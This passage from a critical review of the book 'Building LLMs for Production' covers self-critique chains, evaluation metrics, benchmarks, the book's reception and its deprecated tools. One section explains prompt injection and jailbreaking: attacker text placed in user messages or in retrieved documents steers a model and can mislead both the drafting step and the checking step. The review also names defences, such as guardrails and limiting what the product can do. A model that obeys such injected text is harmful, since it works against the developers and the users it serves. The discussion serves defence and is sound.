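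LangChain calls the class ConstitutionalChain, after Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. In Constitutional AI, a model first learns to critique and revise its own responses according to written principles, then goes through reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI instead of the human preferences used in RLHF. This training changes the model's weights, so the finished model needs no extra calls to benefit from it. LangChain's chain doesn't change the weights, so the chatbot's next draft is as likely to be rude as the last one, and the product has to make extra calls to check every draft.

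### Prompt injection

Activeloop claims that the chain will protect the chatbot against "any form of attack" because users can't see the intermediate outputs, but an attacker can influence the critique without seeing it, since the user's message shapes the draft that the checker reads. In the lesson, the same model writes and checks the draft, so text that misleads one step may well mislead the other.

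Suppose the draft breaks a rule once in 100 conversations and the checker misses one violation in ten. If the misses are independent, one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong. But an attacker who finds a message that gets past both steps can send it again, so that rate wouldn't apply to deliberate attacks. The principle also covers only politeness, so a courteous reply that revealed another customer's address would pass.

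In prompt injection, a model follows an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. Those instructions can be in the user's message or in a web page, email or document that the product retrieves. The attack works because the model receives developer instructions and outside text as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which parts have authority. Activeloop uses "prompt injection" as another name for "prompt hacking", but its examples show users disguising a forbidden request with an innocent pretext, which people now usually call jailbreaking.

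The second edition's section on prompt injection covers the types of attack and their effect on reliability. The only solutions mentioned in Towards AI's list of updates are "guardrails and safeguards", which is too general to act on. Yan and colleagues use "guardrails" for checks that detect unwanted output and then block or regenerate it, such as a moderation service or a filter for personal data. These checks help, but they can miss things. The strongest protection is to limit what the product can do. For example, if the program can't fetch another customer's file, a successful attack can't make the model reveal it.

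### Measuring the model and the search

Output checks and retrieval only help a developer who can tell whether they work. The book's evaluation material starts in chapter 3 with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. In lecture slides on evaluating language models, Yann Dubois interprets perplexity as the number of tokens the model is "hesitating between". Models' perplexity fell from about 70 tokens in 2017 to fewer than 10 in 2023.

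Perplexity is useful to people who train models but of little use to a product team, because a fluent but false statement can have low perplexity. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing them between models can be misleading.

Retrieval metrics are closer to what a RAG developer needs. Hit rate is the share of queries for which the search returns a relevant result. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also rewards putting that result near the top: each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or 0 if there is none, and MRR is the average. Take five queries:

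| Query | Rank of first relevant result | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | None | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 |

The hit rate is 4/5 = 0.8 and the MRR is 2.75/5 = 0.55. If the product passes only the top two chunks to the model, query 5 becomes a miss and the hit rate drops to 0.6. Developers should therefore measure hit rate at the number of chunks their product uses.

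Activeloop's *RAG - Metrics & Evaluation* tests a search that fetches two chunks per question, using two model-written questions for each of 13 chunks. It reports a hit rate of 0.885 and an MRR of 0.731. These scores imply that the right chunk ranked first for 15 questions and second for eight, and was not retrieved for three. Real users would probably get worse results, because a question written from a chunk tends to share its wording. The lesson recommends realistic, hand-written questions for judging user experience.

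### Faithfulness and correctness

Retrieving the right passages doesn't guarantee a good answer, so the lesson adds metrics that use a model as a judge. To measure faithfulness, the model checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. To measure correctness, it compares the answer with a reference answer, which someone has to supply. If an outdated document gives customers 30 days to return goods and the true limit is 14, an answer of "30 days" is faithful but incorrect, and "14 days" is the reverse.

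The lesson confuses faithfulness to a source with truth. Its test document is a fanciful history in which nuclear radiation turns stranded aliens into dinosaurs. GPT-3.5 answered ten questions from this text, GPT-4 judged the answers, and the faithfulness score was 1.0. The lesson concludes that the answers "contain no hallucinations". They did stick to their source, but the score doesn't show that they were true.

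The lesson also reports a relevancy score of 1.0, but the code calculates that number from the faithfulness results, so the score does not measure relevancy. In a separate test on New York City, the printed scores don't match the explanation below them. For example, context precision is 0.60 in the output and 0.2335 in the text.

Yan and colleagues found that model judges are better at telling which of two answers is better than at measuring by how much. They advise showing each pair twice in opposite orders, because position affects the verdict, and keeping the answers similar in length, because judges tend to favour longer ones. A team also can't tell how reliable its faithfulness score is unless it checks the judge against people. In one example Yan and colleagues give, reviewing the judge's critiques with stakeholders raised its agreement with people from 68% to 94% over three rounds.

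### Benchmarks and a product's own tests

Public benchmarks compare models on fixed sets of questions. Activeloop's *Evaluating LLM Performance* introduces GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-bench, HELM and FLASK, and Towards AI lists the same five among the book's topics. Another Activeloop lesson, *Benchmarking Your Own LLM*, tests the RLHF tutorial's model, OPT-1.3B, on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag, where it scores 41.5%.

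That figure could help a team rule out a weak model. It doesn't show whether a chatbot applies the company's refund policy, because the benchmark leaves out the product's prompt, documents, search and users. Many benchmarks also have the scoring problem Kalai and colleagues describe. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval, three of the five benchmarks this lesson introduces, give no reward for abstaining. The lesson advises choosing metrics to suit the use case, but most of it covers running public tests.

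Yan and colleagues recommend collecting inputs and outputs from production and writing at least three checkable expectations for the outputs. For a refund chatbot, a test might require the answer to mention 14 days, avoid promising cash and stay under 100 words. Ordinary code can check all three. The team reruns the tests whenever it edits a prompt, adds documents or changes anything else in the pipeline, so it finds out quickly if a fix for one question has broken another.

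The closest equivalent in the course is the "golden dataset" in the RAG lesson, a set of 177 hand-picked user queries, each paired with the document that answers it. The queries are realistic, but the lesson uses them mainly to benchmark accuracy and doesn't describe rerunning them after every product change. Towards AI's list of the book's evaluation topics is also strong on metrics and tools but doesn't mention tests built from production records, which is a significant gap for a book about production.

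The size of the test set also limits how much reliability a team can claim. If a product passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. By the exact calculation, the lesson's ten faithful answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Even with a perfect score on all 177 golden queries, the rate could be as high as 1.7%. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 tests without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. Production records are the most practical source of that many realistic questions, although someone still has to decide what a good answer to each should contain.

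## Reception, and how the book has aged

The book has received plenty of praise, much of it from people connected to the authors or to the tools they teach. Independent full-length reviews are scarce, so most of the evidence is endorsements, star ratings and short comments from readers.

### Endorsements

The most prominent endorsement is from Jerry Liu, chief executive of LlamaIndex, who called the book "the most comprehensive textbook to date on building LLM applications". Liu is well placed to judge whether the book explains LlamaIndex correctly, but his company also benefits when readers learn its framework. Alex Volkov, who called the book an "essential read", worked at Weights & Biases, and the book uses that company's software to track training runs.

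Towards AI credits experts from Mila, Bouchard's former institute, as well as the curators from Activeloop and LlamaIndex. One endorser, Jeremy Pinto, was a research scientist at Mila. Another, Shashank Kalanithi, a data engineer at Meta, has no such obvious tie.

Bouchard attributes a longer set of testimonials to "early reviewers". Several of these reviewers teach or make videos and podcasts about AI and data science. They can judge whether an explanation is clear, but none of them describes a product built with the book's help, which would be better evidence for a guide to production.

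The wording of one endorsement also changed. On Towards AI's sales page, Pinto wrote that the book's coverage "will be valuable to anyone looking to dive into the field". The website for Bouchard's later book, *AI Engineering For Production*, attributes the same sentence to an unnamed Mila scientist, with "valuable" changed to "invaluable". Pinto may have approved the edit. Both versions come from advertisements, not reviews.

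### Sales, ratings and readers' reviews

Bouchard reports that the book has sold more than 10,000 copies and averages 4.5 stars on Amazon from 213 ratings. At most about 2% of buyers left a rating there.

On Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, Towards AI's book had 51 ratings in April 2026: 19 with five stars, 20 with four, 11 with three and one with two. The average is

(19 × 5 + 20 × 4 + 11 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 51 = 210/51 ≈ 4.1

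Those 51 people chose to leave a rating, and some may have been doing the authors a favour. In the launch announcement, Bouchard suggested a Goodreads review to anyone who wanted "to support us for free". If the 51 had instead been a random sample of readers, the average among all readers would probably be between 3.9 and 4.3. The ratings are good evidence that some readers liked the book, but they don't show whether it taught people to build reliable products.

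The written reviews are more informative, though Goodreads had only four with any detail. The most critical reviewer, writing in June 2025, called the book a strong introduction and praised its explanations of evaluation metrics and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). But the reviewer found too little on hosting models, serving infrastructure and deployment strategies, and thought it read more like an applied research text than an engineering guide.

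The same reader kept returning to the book's discussion of generation speed in tokens per minute. The measure is handy for estimating how long an answer takes to write. At 1,200 tokens per minute, for example, a 300-token answer takes 15 seconds. But the measure leaves out the wait before the first token and any queue that forms when many people use the product at once. A team needs to know about serving infrastructure to shorten those waits.

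The other three reviewers were more positive. In October 2024, one recommended the book to both beginners and experienced practitioners. Ferhat Culfaz praised its breadth and code that same month, but thought it suited people who already knew the basics and wanted to read selectively about particular topics. Josua Naiborhu liked its simple analogies and singled out the last four chapters for their practical work on fine-tuning, quantization and distillation.

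These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a book can explain quantization well and still leave a reader unsure how to keep a service running when traffic triples. Culfaz's comment is harder to reconcile with the sales page, where Towards AI recommends the book to readers with no prior knowledge of AI.

Two reading lists give the book more credit as a production guide. Soma, in *I Read 20+ Books on AI and LLM Engineering*, ranks it sixth and writes that "production" is "doing real work" in the title. *10 Must-Read AI and LLM Engineering Books for Developers in 2026* ranks it fourth and praises its coverage of serving infrastructure, which the June 2025 reader found lacking, but does not include it among the three books it recommends starting with.

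Neither list cites a chapter or an example in support. Both contain the same ten books in different orders and introduce the purchase links with the same phrase, so they may not be independent. Soma discloses that some links earn a commission. The June 2025 review deserves more weight because it makes specific complaints that can be checked against the table of contents.

### Evaluation and deployment in two rival books

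Two close competitors came out within three months of the second edition. *AI Engineering* (Huyen) and *LLM Engineer's Handbook* (Labonne, Iusztin and Vesa, 2024) also cover prompting or RAG, fine-tuning and deployment, but give these topics different amounts of space.

| Book | Evaluation | Deployment and operation |
|---|---|---|
| *Building LLMs for Production*, 12 chapters | One section each in chapters 3 and 9 | One chapter |
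| *AI Engineering*, 10 chapters | Two chapters | One chapter on speed and cost, one on architecture, monitoring and user feedback |
| *LLM Engineer's Handbook*, 11 chapters | One chapter | One chapter each on speed, deployment and operations |

The comparison is rough because chapters vary in length, but the difference is large. Only one of the 22 numbered or titled tutorials in "Building LLMs for Production" is about deployment, and it puts a quantized model on a CPU in Google's cloud. The rest of the deployment chapter explains how to make models smaller or faster and how to run open models on cloud services. No section title mentions monitoring, scaling with demand or recovering from a failed release. The June 2025 reader's complaint therefore looks fair.

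Huyen's evaluation chapters cover the limits of using AI as a judge and give a three-step procedure for a team to test its own product. The team evaluates every component of the system, writes guidelines for what counts as a good answer, then chooses its methods and data. The topics listed for Bouchard and Peters's book include no such procedure.

The *Handbook* takes a single product through the whole process, an "LLM Twin" program that imitates its owner's writing. Readers collect data, fine-tune a Llama model, evaluate the result, deploy it on Amazon's cloud and add prompt monitoring. This shows how a decision at one stage affects the next, which is harder to learn from 22 separate tutorials.

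A rival book may cover a topic only briefly, though. The index to Labonne and colleagues' book lists only two pages for its alerting system. *Building LLMs for Production* also has advantages, including more small projects to try and the RLHF tutorial.

Competing books have attracted more independent attention. Help Net Security reviewed the *LLM Engineer's Handbook*, while Bouchard and Peters's book seems to lack a similar trade-press review. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, published "The AI Engineering Stack", an excerpt from Huyen's *AI Engineering*, with an introduction calling the book the best the newsletter's author had found on the subject. Prospective buyers therefore have more independent information about these competitors, though the attention doesn't make the books better.

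### What became of the tools

Bouchard acknowledged in the launch announcement that the book relied on the tools of its day, such as LlamaIndex, LangChain and Activeloop, but expected its concepts to "stay relevant for a long time". Towards AI promised on the sales page that the core principles would carry over to new generations of models and that a companion website would keep the code and other resources current.

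The book depends heavily on particular tools. Excluding recaps, its twelve chapters have 64 sections, and 18 of the section titles include the name of a framework, product or commercial service. No section title in the ten chapters of Huyen's book does. Kartones's *Book Review* likewise describes Huyen's book as explaining core concepts rather than specific tools or frameworks.

Since the second edition came out, the companies behind four of those tools have withdrawn them or announced their retirement:

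| Tool | Where the book uses it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's ConstitutionalChain | Self-critique tutorials, chapter 8 | LangChain deprecated it and now offers a replacement |
| Cohere's fine-tuning service | Medical tutorial, chapter 11 | Cohere retired it on 15 September 2025 |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | Agent tutorial, chapter 10 | OpenAI set its shutdown for 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Translation tutorial, chapter 1 | OpenAI scheduled its retirement for later in 2026 |

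Deprecated models and code may still be available. OpenAI calls a model deprecated when it has set a shutdown date, and the model works until then. LangChain still distributes ConstitutionalChain in langchain-classic, a package of older code. It has also deprecated LLMChain, a more basic class that joins a prompt to a model, so the change affects more than the self-critique tutorials.

The self-critique technique is still in use, and LangChain's replacement improves on the old version. The model now returns its verdict in a fixed format with a yes-or-no field, and ordinary code requests a rewrite only if the verdict is yes. The critique step now also receives the user's question, but still no retrieved documents.

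Cohere's withdrawal of fine-tuning did more damage to the book. Cohere's *Announcing Major Command Deprecations* (2025) reports that the company retired its fine-tuning features along with several older models, and its list of deprecations describes the change as covering "all of fine-tuning". Readers can still prepare the medical data from chapter 11, but they can't train the model on Cohere's service as the tutorial does. The chapter's LoRA tutorials are safer because they use open models that readers can download and train on their own or rented machines.

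The end of the Assistants API shows how a shutdown can harm a working product. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told users of its website chat assistant that the company would switch off the OpenAI integration on 25 August, a day before the API shut down. OpenWidget did not plan to support OpenAI's replacement, and users would lose access to the assistant's chat history. A developer who stores conversations in a separate database can at least keep the records when a supplier withdraws a service.

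Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo is usually easier. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026) lists it among many older models, including GPT-4, that are due to retire after the Assistants API. Programs don't switch to a newer model automatically, so one that still requests a retired model gets an error. Changing the model's name may take only one line of code, but the new model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the team has to rerun its tests.

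Choosing newer tools would not have solved the problem. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave less than six months' notice that Agent Builder, released after the book's second edition, would shut down on 30 November 2026.

The companion code has not been kept as current as Towards AI promised. SourcePulse's *ragbook-notebooks* showed in April 2026 that the book's code collection had 520 stars on GitHub but had not been updated for about a year, so the last update came before Cohere closed its service. The collection also lacked a shared list of required library versions, which makes the code harder to run after the libraries change.

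Many of the book's techniques are still in use. Cohere's *Understanding the Chat Fine-tuning Results* now has a notice that the fine-tuning feature is gone, but the same documentation still covers embeddings, reranking and tool use, and includes a tutorial on RAG with agents. A developer who learned to compare embeddings from chapter 5 can apply that knowledge with another provider.

The early autonomous agents have aged less well. The blogger Buteau, summarising an article on trends at a 2026 AI engineering conference, says developers have moved past the early excitement over AutoGPT. They now put more effort into the systems around agents, including permissions and evaluation, because full autonomy is still unreliable at scale. The basic loop in chapter 10 is still useful, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI are now mostly of historical interest.

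Bouchard and Peters were largely right that the concepts would outlast the tools. That is a modest achievement, since embeddings and retrieval were already established in 2024 and every competing book teaches them too. Someone buying the book now will find the explanations more useful than the code.

### The authors' later advice and their new book

The authors' advice has changed in emphasis. *How to Really Build on Top of LLMs* (Bouchard, 2025) recommends starting with prompting, adding RAG when the model lacks information, and considering fine-tuning only for specific, repeated tasks with plenty of examples. It advises adding each layer only when evaluation shows a need for it.

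Suppose a product fails 30 of 200 test questions. The team reads the failures and finds that 20 answers lacked a fact that was in the company's documents, eight had the wrong format, and two had other errors. Perfect retrieval would raise the success rate from 85% to 95%, and also fixing the format would raise it to 99%. Fine-tuning the model first would have been an expensive way to address failures caused mostly by missing information.

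For format errors, Bouchard recommends structured outputs, in which the model's answer has to fit a set pattern. One method restricts the tokens the model can choose at each step. If the next item must be a number of days, for example, the program can block every token that isn't part of a number. This is stricter than asking for a format in the prompt and parsing the reply, but the number can still be wrong.

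Bouchard also calls evaluation the "pillar" of any LLM product and says teams usually skip it, along with failure analysis. This is sound advice, and it emphasizes evaluation more than the 2024 book does.

By 2026, Bouchard and Peters had decided that another update would not be enough. When they returned to the book, they found that "almost the entire conversation had moved", with new tools, designs, kinds of failure and evaluation methods. They said they had written a new book instead of "a second edition", although Towards AI had already published a revised edition in October 2024.

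The new book, *AI Engineering For Production*, keeps prompting, retrieval and agents but treats evaluation and monitoring as a separate layer. It also covers "harnesses", the code around a model that handles tasks such as retries and fallbacks. Bouchard promises representative test cases for checking whether a prompt change helped, records for tracing why an answer failed, and human approval where mistakes would do the most harm. The book is meant to focus on decisions and failures that outlast any one framework.

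These plans address most of what the June 2025 reader found missing from the first book. The authors now describe that book as having taken readers "to their first working LLM application", a more modest aim than its title suggests. They scheduled an online launch event for the new book on 10 November 2026. In late October its cover was still marked "coming soon", and it is unclear whether the book went on sale on the launch date.
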